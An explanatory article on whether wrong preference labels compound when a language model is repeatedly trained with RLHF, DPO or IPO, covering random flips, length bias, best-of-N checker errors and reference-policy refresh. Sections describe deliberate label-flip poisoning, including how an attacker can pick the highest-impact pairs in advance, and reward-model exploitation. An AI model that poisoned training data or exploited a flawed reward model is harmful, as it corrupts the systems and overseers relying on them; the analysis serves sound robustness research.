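# Do wrong labels compound when a language model is repeatedly trained on preferences over its own outputs?

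## The training loop and the ways its labels go wrong

Preference training teaches a language model from comparisons between answers. A language model writes text one word or word-piece at a time, choosing each by probability, so it gives some probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Developers train it first on a large amount of text and then on examples of instructions carried out well. Next, a person or another program picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developers adjust the model to make answers like the winner more probable and answers like the loser less so. The older version of this stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Comparisons are popular because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to score a single answer accurately, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Workflow*, an open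 recipe for running the process.

Developers can train a model on a fixed set of comparisons once, but training moves the model away from the answers in that set. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, in which the average ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and under the starting model exceeded e^25, or about 70 billion. The old comparisons give developers little information about answers so unlikely under the starting model. Many developers therefore sample new answers from the latest model, label them and train again. A wrong label in one round then affects which answers are compared in the next, and researchers disagree about whether such mistakes fade or grow.

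### One round with one prompt

The policy, written π, is the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers, and π_t is the policy after round t. Suppose the model is given the prompt "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?" and writes two answers. Answer A correctly explains in two sentences that the green pigment breaks down and yellow pigments that were in the leaf all along show through. Answer B has five paragraphs with headings and wrongly claims that the tree makes yellow pigment in autumn to keep the leaf warm.

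A labeler then decides which answer is better. A botanist would pick A. A reward model (a second neural network, trained on past comparisons to score answers) may have learned to score longer answers higher, in which case it picks B. The entry "B beat A" goes into the training set, where it looks like every other entry. Training then raises the probability of B and lowers that of A, and because a neural network generalizes, long and confident answers to other questions also become a little more probable. In the next round, the new policy answers new prompts, and more of the pairs contain an answer like B.

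A real training loop differs mainly in scale. Dong and colleagues ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. For every prompt, the current policy wrote 16 answers, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a training pair. Pairs from all earlier rounds stayed in the training set. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a strong baseline, the starting model won 10.2% of comparisons after a correction for length. One pass of training on a fixed dataset brought this to 22.5%, and the three rounds brought it to 31.3%. So the loop improved the model despite the wrong labels. The final model also wrote much longer answers, and Dong and colleagues suspected that their reward model was the cause.

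### From comparisons to a new policy

Write r* for the true reward, how good an answer really is, and r̂ for the labeler's score, how good the labeler takes it to be. The difference between them is the labeler's error. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(labeler prefers A to B) = σ(r̂(A) − r̂(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The probability that a labeler prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. With a gap of 0, each answer is equally likely to be chosen. The higher-scoring answer is chosen 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. Even a labeler whose scores are exactly right therefore prefers the worse answer 27% of the time at a gap of 1, so one odd choice is little evidence about the labeler. Lasting damage comes from a labeler whose choices, over many comparisons,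 differ in frequency from those r* would produce. Dong and colleagues concede that this preference model may not fully describe people, but it underlies nearly all the mathematics of the field.

Given the scores, training looks for the policy that maximizes

(average r̂ of the answers that π writes) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, in the simplest case the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from it: draw answers from π and average the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y). The weight τ sets the price of moving, so a large τ keeps the policy close to the reference. The problem has an exact solution:

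π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/τ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution is easier to read in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers:

log[π(B)/π(A)] = log[π_ref(B)/π_ref(A)] + (r̂(B) − r̂(A))/τ

Training moves the log-odds between two answers toward a target, which is the reference's log-odds plus the score gap divided by τ. If the reference gives the two leaf answers equal probability and the labeler scores B one point higher, the target at τ = 1 makes B about 2.7 times as probable as A. With τ = 0.1, which Dong and colleagues used, the factor is about 22,000. Real runs stop well short of these targets because they make only a pass or two over the data.

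Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula around. Solved for the score, it reads r̂(y) = τ·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + τ·log Z. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and in the difference the unmanageable Z cancels. The policy can therefore stand in for the reward model, and training can fit it straight to the labels. For each pair in which the answer w beat the answer l, the DPO loss is

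−log σ( τ·log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − τ·log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] )

and training lowers its average over all pairs. The loss is small once the policy has raised w well above l relative to the reference. Each pair pushes on the policy with a strength that depends on how badly the policy still disagrees with the label. At the start of a round in which the policy equals its reference, that strength is one half for every pair, so "B beat A" pushes as hard as any correct entry.

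The literature uses β in opposite senses. Rafailov and colleagues write β for the weight of the KL penalty, and Dong and colleagues write η for the same thing. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give the penalty the weight 1/β, so a large β there means a weak penalty. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, print the loss of Rafailov and colleagues with β in its usual place, yet warn that a large β can let the policy stray too far. From here on, τ is the weight of the penalty, so a large τ keeps the policy close to the reference.

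Training over several rounds requires choosing a reference for each round. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, always use the starting model π_0, and they contrast this with a recipe that uses the previous round's policy. The refresh share α ranges from 0, for a reference that stays fixed, to 1, for one that moves all the way to the current model every round. The reference is separate from the weights a round starts from. Dong and colleagues start each round from the previous round's weights, which halves their training time, while the penalty still pulls toward π_0. The on-policy share s, which matters later, is the fraction of compared answers that come from the current model rather than a fixed source.

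### Who does the labeling

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists people, stronger models and the model itself as possible labelers for such loops. What happens to an error depends on whether the labeler can change while the policy does.

A frozen reward model is trained once on human comparisons and then scores every round, so its blind spots stay the same throughout. The same is true of an outside AI judge, as long as the developers don't replace it. In online AI feedback, one of the methods in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a separate language model chooses the better of two answers sampled from the current policy.

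When a model grades its own answers, each round of training also changes the labeler. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 70B write four answers to each prompt and score each one from 0 to 5 against written criteria. They averaged three scorings per answer, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and trained on the pairs with DPO. Each model started from the previous one and then judged the data for the next. They argue that a frozen reward model limits what the loop can achieve because it never improves. They report that their model became a better judge over successive rounds, though a judge that changes with training could also become worse.

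Users are a fourth kind of labeler, because companies update deployed models on feedback from conversations and on tests that show different users different versions. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that users may systematically favor flattery, optimism or warmth, and that their tastes may drift toward whatever the model already does. Their experiment based on this concern assumes that users always prefer the newer model. The winning answer comes from the latest policy and the losing one from the starting model, so s is one half.

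Finally, developers can train a new reward model each round on comparisons between the current policy's answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Because human labels are expensive, they simulated them with a gold reward model, whose judgments they treated as correct. The gold model has 7 billion parameters, and the smaller of the reward models trained on its labels has 70 million. This setup lets them measure harm as the gap between the small model's rewards and the gold model's. But outside the simulation, new labels aren't correct by definition. Retraining only moves the reward model toward the preferences of the people who supply the labels, so if they also like long answers, it won't remove that preference.

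### Three kinds of error

The mildest kind of label error is the random flip. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) define it in *Provably Robust DPO*: each true preference is reversed with a probability ε below one half, regardless of the answers. If a labeler without flips would choose A over B 73% of the time, flips at ε = 0.2 reduce that to 64%. A tired annotator who clicks the wrong button makes roughly this kind of error. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) treats ambiguous pairs as a separate category, in which labels get closer to random guesses as the ambiguity grows.

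Systematic bias favors the same kind of answer every time, and a preference for longer answers is the usual example. Dong and colleagues had their starting model write several answers to each of 2,000 prompts, then computed the correlation between an answer's length and its score for each prompt. The correlation averaged 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, a reward model that others had published, and 0.06 for their own reward model. These correlations do not measure error directly, since longer answers are sometimes better and some of the preference may be correct. But collecting more labels from the same reward model would not reveal the incorrect part, because all the labels would share the same bias.

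In adversarial corruption, someone deliberately reverses labels on the comparisons where this does the most harm. For example, a group of users might vote for one kind of answer on one subject and vote honestly on everything else. The share of wrong labels can be tiny. An error rate of one in a hundred in an audit does not distinguish such an attack from carelessness, although the two may affect the policy very differently.

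### Four fates of an error

Wrong labels in round one can leave the policy's log-odds for answer B over answer A higher than correct labels would have. This excess is called the displacement. Over further rounds, it can shrink toward zero, stay constant, grow by about the same amount each round, or grow by a larger amount each round. If it stays constant, the loop has settled at the wrong fixed point, where a fixed point is a policy that another round of the same training leaves unchanged. The increases get larger when the displaced policy makes the next round's labels worse.

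The table shows the policy's probability of choosing B when A and B are the only options. In this hypothetical example, correct labels would leave the two answers equally probable, and the displacement after round one is 0.5.

| Fate | Displacement | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fades | halves each round | 62% | 56% | 53% | 52% | 51% |
| Persists | stays at 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
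| Adds up | grows by 0.5 each round | 62% | 73% | 82% | 88% | 92% |
| Feeds on itself | doubles each round | 62% | 73% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The two growing cases are identical after two rounds and only six points apart after three. This makes them hard to tell apart in short experiments, and Dong and colleagues stopped at three rounds, while Yuan and colleagues trained on self-made labels only twice. Roe and colleagues use the coarser categories of decay, maintenance and amplification, and amplification covers both kinds of growth. An AI judge scores a trait's strength out of 100, and they count a run as amplifying if, at some point from the fourth cycle on, that score is at least 15 points higher than it was in the first trained model.

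Published papers reach different conclusions about whether errors grow or fade over repeated rounds. Fu and Xue write that label noise accumulates in iterative DPO when each round's policy becomes the next round's reference. Fu and colleagues prove that when a model rewards its own answers by the probability it gives them, the influence of a poor starting model decays exponentially with the number of rounds. Wolf and colleagues found that exploitation of the reward model's flaws tended to shrink over rounds, though some remained after four rounds. These loops differ in their labelers and reference policies, so the results need not contradict one another. Roe and colleagues got both outcomes from one set-up. Traits grew reliably when each cycle of DPO continued from the previous cycle's weights, and mostly held steady or decayed when each cycle restarted from the original model.

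## What one round of training does with wrong labels

Wrong labels affect the policy through the margin, which is the score gap between two answers estimated from the comparisons. The training target is a shift in the log-odds equal to the margin divided by τ. Random flips shrink the margin without changing its sign, but a systematic bias or an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can reverse the sign.

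### Random flips

Let p be the probability that a labeler without flips prefers A to B, and let each label then flip with probability ε. A can win because the labeler preferred it and the label survived, or because the labeler preferred B and the label flipped:

p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). If ε is below one half, 1 − 2ε is positive, so an answer that would win most comparisons with correct labels still wins most of them.

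The learned margin is the log-odds of p̃. When the true margin is 1, flips at ε = 0.2 cut A's share of wins from 73% to 64% and the learned margin to ln(0.639/0.361), or about 0.57. At τ = 1, the training target then multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.8 instead of 2.7. Flips multiply a small margin by about 1 − 2ε, which has the same effect as a larger τ. They shrink large margins proportionally more. Because no answer can win more than a share 1 − ε of its comparisons, the learned margin at ε = 0.2 never exceeds ln 4, about 1.39, however much better A is.

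DPO settles at this value because the many weak pushes from correct labels balance the few strong pushes from reversed ones. Correct and reversed labels start out pushing equally hard, but once the policy has learned a margin of 1, a correct label pushes with strength 0.27 and a reversed one with strength 0.73, because the reversed label contradicts what the policy has learned.

This reasoning assumes plenty of labels. When labels are limited, flips also make the estimate noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues analyzed a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate ε, using policies whose log-odds depend linearly on fixed features of the answers. In their error bound, the number of comparisons needed for a given quality grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 2.8 at ε = 0.2 and 25 at ε = 0.4.

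Wrong labels also did harm in experiments with ordinary DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small early language model, to write positive film reviews, and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, a sentiment classifier that stood in for the true reward gave the reviews an average score of 0.88, against 0.99 for a model trained on clean labels. The standard deviation was 0.32, about what would result if one review in eight scored near zero and the rest near one. So the flips probably lowered the average more by making a few reviews fail completely than by making all of them slightly less positive.

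Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, varied the flip rate while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 19,852 comparisons. A separate reward model judged each trained model's answers against those of the same model trained without added flips, so a model of equal quality would win 50% of the time. The win rate was 45.9% at 10% flips, 41.7% at 20% and 34.5% at 30%.

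Smaller margins could explain part of the loss, since a policy that moves less toward good answers should lose to one that moves further. But flipped labels also change the direction in which the policy moves. In simulations with a known true preference, Luo and colleagues measured the angle between the direction DPO learned and the correct one. It averaged 22 degrees with flip rates between 10% and 40%, and about 9 degrees when they undid the flips.

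### Bias and deliberate flips

A biased labeler adds something to the margin. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, write the probability that the labeler prefers A as

σ(r*(A) − r*(B) + δ)

where δ is the labeler's bias on that comparison. Suppose A is better by 1, but B is longer and the labeler overrates length by 1.5. The learned margin is then −0.5, and the worse answer wins 62% of the time.

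The table compares learned margins under random flips and under this bias.

| True margin in favor of A | 20% random flips | 40% random flips | Bias of 1.5 toward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.19 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.37 | 1.5 |

Bias does the most harm where the answers are close in quality. When two answers are equally good, random flips don't change the policy's target, but a bias of 0.5 toward one of them shifts the log-odds by 0.5 at τ = 1. The hypothetical example in the previous section starts from this shift.

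Luo and colleagues also simulated label flips that depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. At the same flip rates as before, the average error in DPO's learned direction rose from 22 to 34 degrees. The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to the damage unless one also knows whether the errors have something in common.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that a reward model can be about as accurate as one trained on clean labels if it estimates δ for each comparison along with the rewards. But their proof requires the number of biased comparisons to grow more slowly than the dataset. A labeler that overrates length does so in a roughly constant share of comparisons, so the proof doesn't apply to that bias.

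An attacker can do more damage than random errors with fewer wrong labels. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons concern one subject, and that the true margin is 1 everywhere. Randomly flipping 1% of all labels would reduce the learned margin to 0.98. If an attacker instead reverses all 1,000 labels on that subject, the total error rate is still 1%, but the labels on that subject imply a margin of −1. Training on the other subjects may counteract some of this, because a network generalizes between subjects.

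*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) explains why an attacker can plan such flips before training. When a policy's log-odds are linear in fixed features, flipping a label changes that pair's gradient by τ times the difference between the two answers' features. This change stays the same throughout training, so an attacker can rank the pairs beforehand and flip those whose answers' features differ most.

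To test this, Yang and colleagues reversed the 30% of labels with the greatest effect in a set of 160,000 comparisons. They describe this rate as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. Ordinary DPO then produced a policy with a KL divergence of 0.155 from the one trained on clean labels. When they left the 48,000 highest-impact pairs out of training, the divergence was 0.018. Most of the damage therefore came from training on those pairs with reversed labels, and losing their information did much less harm.

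### Picking the best of many answers

Labels can also go wrong because of how developers choose the answers to compare. When a reward model ranks 16 answers, as in the loop Dong and colleagues ran, an answer can come first because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so picking the top answer favors overrated answers as well as good ones.

For a rough idea of the size of this effect, suppose that the true reward and the reward model's error vary independently between answers, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then has a true reward 1.25 above average, and the reward model overrates it by another 1.25. The reward model underrates the lowest-scoring answer by the same amount. With 4 answers, both figures are 0.73. More samples improve the winning answer but also increase the error in its score. If extreme values are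 more common among the errors than among the true rewards, the error makes up a growing share of the winner's score as the number of samples rises.

In mathematics, developers often use a checker, also called a verifier, that passes or fails a final answer by comparing it with a known solution. Suppose a checker passes all right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 5% of the time on some problem, 5% of its answers are right and pass, and another 4.75% are wrong and pass, so about half of the passed answers are right. If the model is right 0.5% of the time, about 9% of the passed answers are right.

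Drawing more samples changes which problems supply training data, but not these shares for a given problem. With N = 4 samples, about 20% of the problems in the 0.5% group yield at least one passing answer, and with N = 64 about 97% do. Suppose that half of the problems are this hard and that the model solves each of the others on half of its attempts. Raising N from 4 to 64 then lowers the share of passed answers that are right from 80% to 53%, because nearly all the easy problems were already in the data.

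*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves that passing wrong answers limits the precision of best-of-N selection however large N is, while rejecting right answers only slows progress. The claim about rejections holds fully only if the checker never passes a wrong answer. In the example above, if the checker also rejected half of the right answers, the share of right answers among those it passed would fall from 51% to 34% on the problems that the model solves 5% of the time.

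### The case against large N in iterative DPO

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, base an argument against large N on this effect. They study the standard recipe for iterative DPO in mathematics, in which the model writes N solutions to each problem and DPO trains on one that passes the checker and one that fails. Write c for the model's chance of solving a problem and f for the checker's chance of passing a wrong solution. The share of passed solutions that are wrong is

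(1 − c)f / (c + (1 − c)f)

N doesn't appear in this formula, but it matters because a larger N admits problems that the model passes only once in many attempts. If the first pass comes at attempt N, the observed pass rate is 1/N, and a low pass rate suggests a low c. With f at 5%, their estimate of the wrong share among these newly admitted solutions is 16% at N = 4, 37% at N = 8 and 79% at N = 16. From N = 20 it is 100%, which is an artifact of using a single best estimate of c. In their more careful proof, which treats every value of c as equally likely beforehand, the expected wrong share still rises with every increase in N.

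Both versions assume that f is the same for every problem and that the checker never rejects a right solution. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that f varies in practice, since a guess is more likely to match the reference answer on a multiple-choice question than on an open one. If wrong solutions to hard problems rarely match the reference answer, f falls as problems get harder and the effect weakens.

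They did not measure f, but they measured the share of wrong solutions among those that passed. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters wrote up to eight solutions to each problem. The problems were split into three groups by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a fail. Three mathematicians with doctorates then judged 100 passing solutions from each group, without knowing which group they came from. They judged 28% of the passing solutions to be wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49% for those that took five to eight.

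With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is unlikely to be. Only one mathematician judged each solution, so it is unknown how often they would have disagreed. Two AI judges found the same upward trend at much lower levels, from 12% to 24% and from 7% to 13%. The AI judges were told to fail a solution with a correct final answer but unsound reasoning. If the mathematicians applied the same standard, many of the solutions they marked wrong had the right answer, and the checker worked as designed.

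Rao and colleagues propose an alternative called PACE (Proximal Alignment via Corrective Exploration), which draws only two solutions per problem. If one passes and the other fails, they form a training pair. If both pass, PACE drops the problem. If both fail, the model receives one of its failed attempts along with the correct final answer and writes a corrected solution. PACE then removes the final answer from the correction and has the model complete it again from the reasoning alone. Only if the model reaches the correct answer again does PACE form a pair, with the correction as the winner and a failed attempt as the loser.

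They ran four rounds with 40,000 problems each and replaced the reference policy with the current model after every round. The table shows average percent accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
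| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 57.6 |

PACE matched or nearly matched the best result at N = 16 in about a fifth to a quarter of the time per problem. The evidence that a large N lowers accuracy is weaker. Accuracy fell with N only for Llama, by about one point, and rose by about one point for Qwen3-4B. When Rao and colleagues gave every method the same 5,000 training pairs, accuracy was 21.3% or 21.4% for every N from 2 to 16, although they describe a decline at N = 16 in their text.

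They also argue that, even with a perfect checker, a large N requires the model to move further from the reference policy, because it has to learn solutions it almost never writes. On test problems, they measured a KL divergence of 0.0031 for N = 2, 0.0071 for N = 16 and 0.0029 for PACE.

In a final test, the reference answer was replaced with "0" for a random 20% of the problems, so the errors always favored the same answer. With N = 16, the model produced a solution matching the false "0" in 28.1% of samples, compared with 4.3% with N = 2 and 4.9% with PACE. After four rounds, Llama's accuracy was 19.1% with N = 16 and 20.4% with PACE.

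But N = 2, which let through the fewest false answers, did worst by far. Its accuracy fell from 20.0% after the first round to 12.7% after the fourth. Rao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training pairs, but the corruption had removed only about 12% of them, and with clean labels N = 2 had done better than N = 16 on the same model. They don't report how much results varied between random seeds in this test, so the drop may be partly chance. As it stands, the test favors PACE over both settings of the standard recipe and does not support the idea that drawing fewer samples protects enough against wrong labels.

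## Many rounds with a labeler that never changes

A frozen reward model that overrates long answers in round one overrates them by the same amount in round ten. Whether these errors compound depends mostly on the reference policy. If the reference stays fixed, the exact solution is the same in every round of training, so wrong labels shift the policy only once. If the reference moves with the model, they shift the policy again each round.

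### Fixed, moving and partly moving references

Suppose that training reaches its exact solution in every round and that r̂ never changes. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) build each round's reference by averaging the log-probabilities of the current policy, with weight α, and a fixed policy, with weight 1 − α. The reference's log-odds are therefore the same weighted average of the two policies' log-odds. Training then adds the score gap divided by τ to the reference's log-odds.

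Let the fixed policy be the starting model. Write g for the amount that training adds, g = (r̂(B) − r̂(A))/τ, and D_t for the total change in the log-odds of B over A after round t. Then

D_t = α · D_(t−1) + g, with D_0 = 0

Chen and colleagues use a recursion of this kind in their proofs. The three cases and numerical examples below come from working through the recursion by hand, not from measurements on language models.

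With a fixed reference, α is 0 and D_t equals g, so every round has the same problem and the same solution. The policy therefore reaches a fixed point after round one, and the displacement from wrong labels persists but does not grow in later rounds.

With a fully moving reference, α is 1 and D_T equals T·g after T rounds. For the whole policy this means

π_T(y) = π_0(y) · exp(T · r̂(y)/τ) / Z

The log-odds grow linearly, and the policy ends up giving nearly all its probability to the answer with the highest r̂. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, state a more general version of this formula. They train image question-answering models in three stages, on easy, medium and hard comparisons, and use each stage's final model as the reference for the next. Because the comparisons differ between stages, the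 sum of the stages' rewards replaces T·r̂. They consider the moving reference an advantage, since the KL penalty restarts from zero at each stage and doesn't tie the model to a distant starting point. But any errors in a stage's labels also enter the sum.

With a refresh share between 0 and 1, the recursion gives

D_T = g · (1 − α^T)/(1 − α)

which levels off at g/(1 − α). The final shift is twice the one-round shift at α = 0.5, ten times at α = 0.9 and a hundred times at α = 0.99. The approach is slow when α is large: at α = 0.9 the policy needs 22 rounds to cover 90% of the distance.

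Moving the reference therefore has the same effect as lowering τ. Ten rounds at τ = 1 with a fully moving reference produce the same policy as one round at τ = 0.1. A refresh share of 0.9 at τ = 1 eventually produces that policy too. A developer who reports τ = 1 but refreshes the reference may be applying a much weaker penalty than one who uses τ = 1 with a fixed reference.

Some recipes refresh the reference irregularly. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) update it only when the policy's KL divergence from it exceeds a threshold. With two answers and an unchanging labeler, the updates would eventually stop, because the same shift in log-odds produces less KL divergence once one answer dominates. A shift of 0.3 produces a KL divergence of 0.011 when the answers start out equally probable, but only 0.0018 when one already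 has 95% probability. The log-odds would then stop growing at a level that depends on the threshold.

### Two answers over many rounds

In this example, τ = 1 and the starting model gives A and B equal probability. A is truly better by 0.5, but the labeler overrates B by 0.8, so the learned margin is 0.3 in favor of B. The table shows the probability of B, the worse answer.

| Refresh share α | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 50 |
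|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed) | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 61% | 64% | 65% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 64% | 77% | 88% | 95% |
| 1 (moving) | 57% | 65% | 82% | 95% | over 99.9% |

If the bias falls to 0.3, the learned margin is 0.2 in favor of A, and A gets 55% after one round. Ten rounds with a moving reference bring it to 88%. Iteration magnifies the labeler's preference at the same rate whether that preference is right or wrong.

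A small difference in bias can decide the outcome. After one round, A has 52% with a bias of 0.4 and 48% with a bias of 0.6, a difference few evaluations would detect. After 50 rounds with a moving reference, A has over 99% with the smaller bias and under 1% with the larger.

Repeated training can also improve the policy for a while before the labeler's bias makes it worse. Suppose there is a third answer, C, and the true rewards are 0.5 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C. The labeler scores A and C correctly but gives B 0.8. If all three answers start out equally probable, the policy's average true reward is −0.5. With a moving reference, it rises to 0.14 after one round and 0.17 after two, because the policy stops writing C. A developer who stopped there would have seen only improvement. The average then falls to 0.14 after three rounds and 0.02 after ten, as B replaces A. The labeler overrates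 B in every round, but while C is common, this matters less than its correct judgment of C.

### Errors that differ between rounds

Some labeling errors happen only once. Suppose a bad batch of labels in one round adds an extra amount e to the log-odds, and all later labels are correct. If the reference is fixed and training uses only the newest labels, the next round removes e completely. With a refresh share of α, e is multiplied by α each round. With a fully moving reference, e stays forever, but the correct signal keeps growing and eventually outweighs it.

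New, independent errors in each round partly cancel. If each round's error has a standard deviation of ω on the log-odds scale, the sum of T errors has a standard deviation of √T·ω, while the signal grows to T·g. For example, suppose the labels favor A by g = 0.2 on average and ω is 0.6, roughly the uncertainty from a dozen comparisons between the two answers. With a moving reference, the chance that the policy favors the wrong answer is 37% after one round, 15% after ten and less than 0.1% after a hundred.

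The table shows how much each kind of error shifts the log-odds, again when each round trains only on its own labels.

| Error | Fixed reference | Refresh share α | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one round only | gone after the next round | shrinks by a factor of α per round | stays at full size |
| The same in every round | stays at its one-round size | grows to 1/(1 − α) times that size | grows in proportion to T |
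| New and independent each round | keeps its one-round size | grows to 1/√(1 − α²) times that size | grows in proportion to √T |

At α = 0.9, a repeated error grows tenfold and independent errors grow about 2.3-fold. If the developers also keep the pairs from all earlier rounds, as Dong and colleagues did, independent errors average out even with a fixed reference, and their effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

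Errors that look random may still belong in the middle row. A frozen reward model might overrate one answer and underrate a similar one for no apparent reason, but it will give both the same scores next time. If the policy keeps producing such answers, the errors repeat as a bias toward length does. Only something that varies between rounds, such as a new annotator or an accidentally flipped label, produces independent errors.

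Random label flips shrink the margin in every round, so they slow the loop without changing its direction. With a flip rate of ε = 0.2 and a true margin of 1, a loop with a moving reference needs about 1.75 times as many rounds to reach the same log-odds.

### How real training departs from the exact solution

Real runs cover only part of the distance to the target in each round. Suppose that each round starts from the previous round's weights and covers a tenth of the remaining distance. With a fixed reference, the log-odds shift after rounds one, two and three is 0.10g, 0.19g and 0.27g. With a moving reference, it is 0.10g, 0.20g and 0.30g. These would be hard to distinguish in a three-round experiment, so growth over a few rounds doesn't prove that errors will keep adding up. The longer answers that Dong and colleagues saw after three rounds with a fixed reference could come from a policy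 still moving toward a fixed target. If each round instead restarted from the original weights and kept the original reference, the shift would stay at 0.10g, which fits the contrast that Roe and colleagues found between continued and restarted runs.

For a fixed reference to stop the growth, the labels must also be partly random. In the Bradley-Terry model, a labeler that scores B higher by 0.3 still picks A 43% of the time, which keeps the target log-odds finite. But a reward model that always picks the higher-scoring answer never picks A. DPO's loss then keeps falling as the log-odds of B over A rise, with no finite minimum. Each pair's gradient weight shrinks as the policy moves, but slowly when τ is small. At τ = 0.1, the weight is still 0.27 after the log-odds have shifted by 10, which multiplies the odds by 22,000. Wrong labels from such a reward model can therefore do more damage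 every round, even with a fixed reference, until the developers stop training.

### When the compared answers come from the current policy

So far, the choice of which answers the loop compares hasn't mattered. Chen and colleagues prove that this choice doesn't affect DPO's exact solution if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, but does under any other pattern of preferences. Even random flips make the labels depart from Bradley-Terry when there are more than two answers, because they shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones, so the margins no longer add up.

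Their main analysis concerns identity preference optimization, or IPO, a relative of DPO that uses win rates directly instead of converting them into Bradley-Terry scores. They describe preferences by a matrix P, whose entries give the probability that one answer beats another. The exact solution for one round is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/τ) / Z

where w(y) is the average probability that y beats an answer from the sampling distribution. A share s of the sampled answers comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The opponents that an answer meets therefore influence its score.

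On-policy sampling can make an error grow faster. In the earlier example, the labeler scores A at 0.5, B at 0.8 and C at −2. A and B each beat C more than 90% of the time, so comparisons with C barely separate them. B's average win rate exceeds A's by only 0.024 when nine in ten sampled answers are C, but by 0.069 when one in ten is C. The loop samples from the policy, so as the policy goes from the first mix to the second, the same mistake about B moves it almost three times as far per round.

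Chen and colleagues prove a general version for preferences in which a stronger answer does at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent. Sampling more from the top of the ranking widens the gap between two answers if the stronger one's advantage is concentrated on highly ranked opponents. They show that this condition holds for the best answers when a few good candidates compete and a long tail of poor ones loses to all of them, which plausibly describes the answers a language model can write.

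But sampling from the current policy can also correct a ranking. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. If 80% of the sampled answers are C and 10% each are A and B, A's average win rate is 59% and B's is 85%, so IPO ranks B above A even though A wins every direct matchup. If instead 80% are A and 10% each are B and C, A has the higher win rate, 52% to about 47% for B. None of the labels are wrong in this example. Chen and colleagues prove that no single sampling distribution ranks the answer that wins every matchup first for all possible preferences. But whenever such an answer exists, some sampling distribution ranks it first, and their proof uses one that concentrates on that answer.

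### Cycles

Preferences can also go in a circle, so that A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. A single reward model can't produce a cycle because it ranks answers by score. An AI judge can produce one if it weighs different qualities in different comparisons, as can a group of people with different tastes.

Chen and colleagues analyze the symmetric case, in which each answer beats the next with probability ½ + a and the policy starts near equal probabilities. When the policy leans toward A, more of the comparisons involve A, so C wins more often and the policy moves toward C. Comparisons with C then favor B, and so on. For IPO, the policy moves away from the balanced state and circles around it if

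α² + a²s²/(3τ²) > 1

For DPO, the second term is 16 times as large, so a fully moving reference with any on-policy sampling makes the balanced state unstable, however small the cycle.

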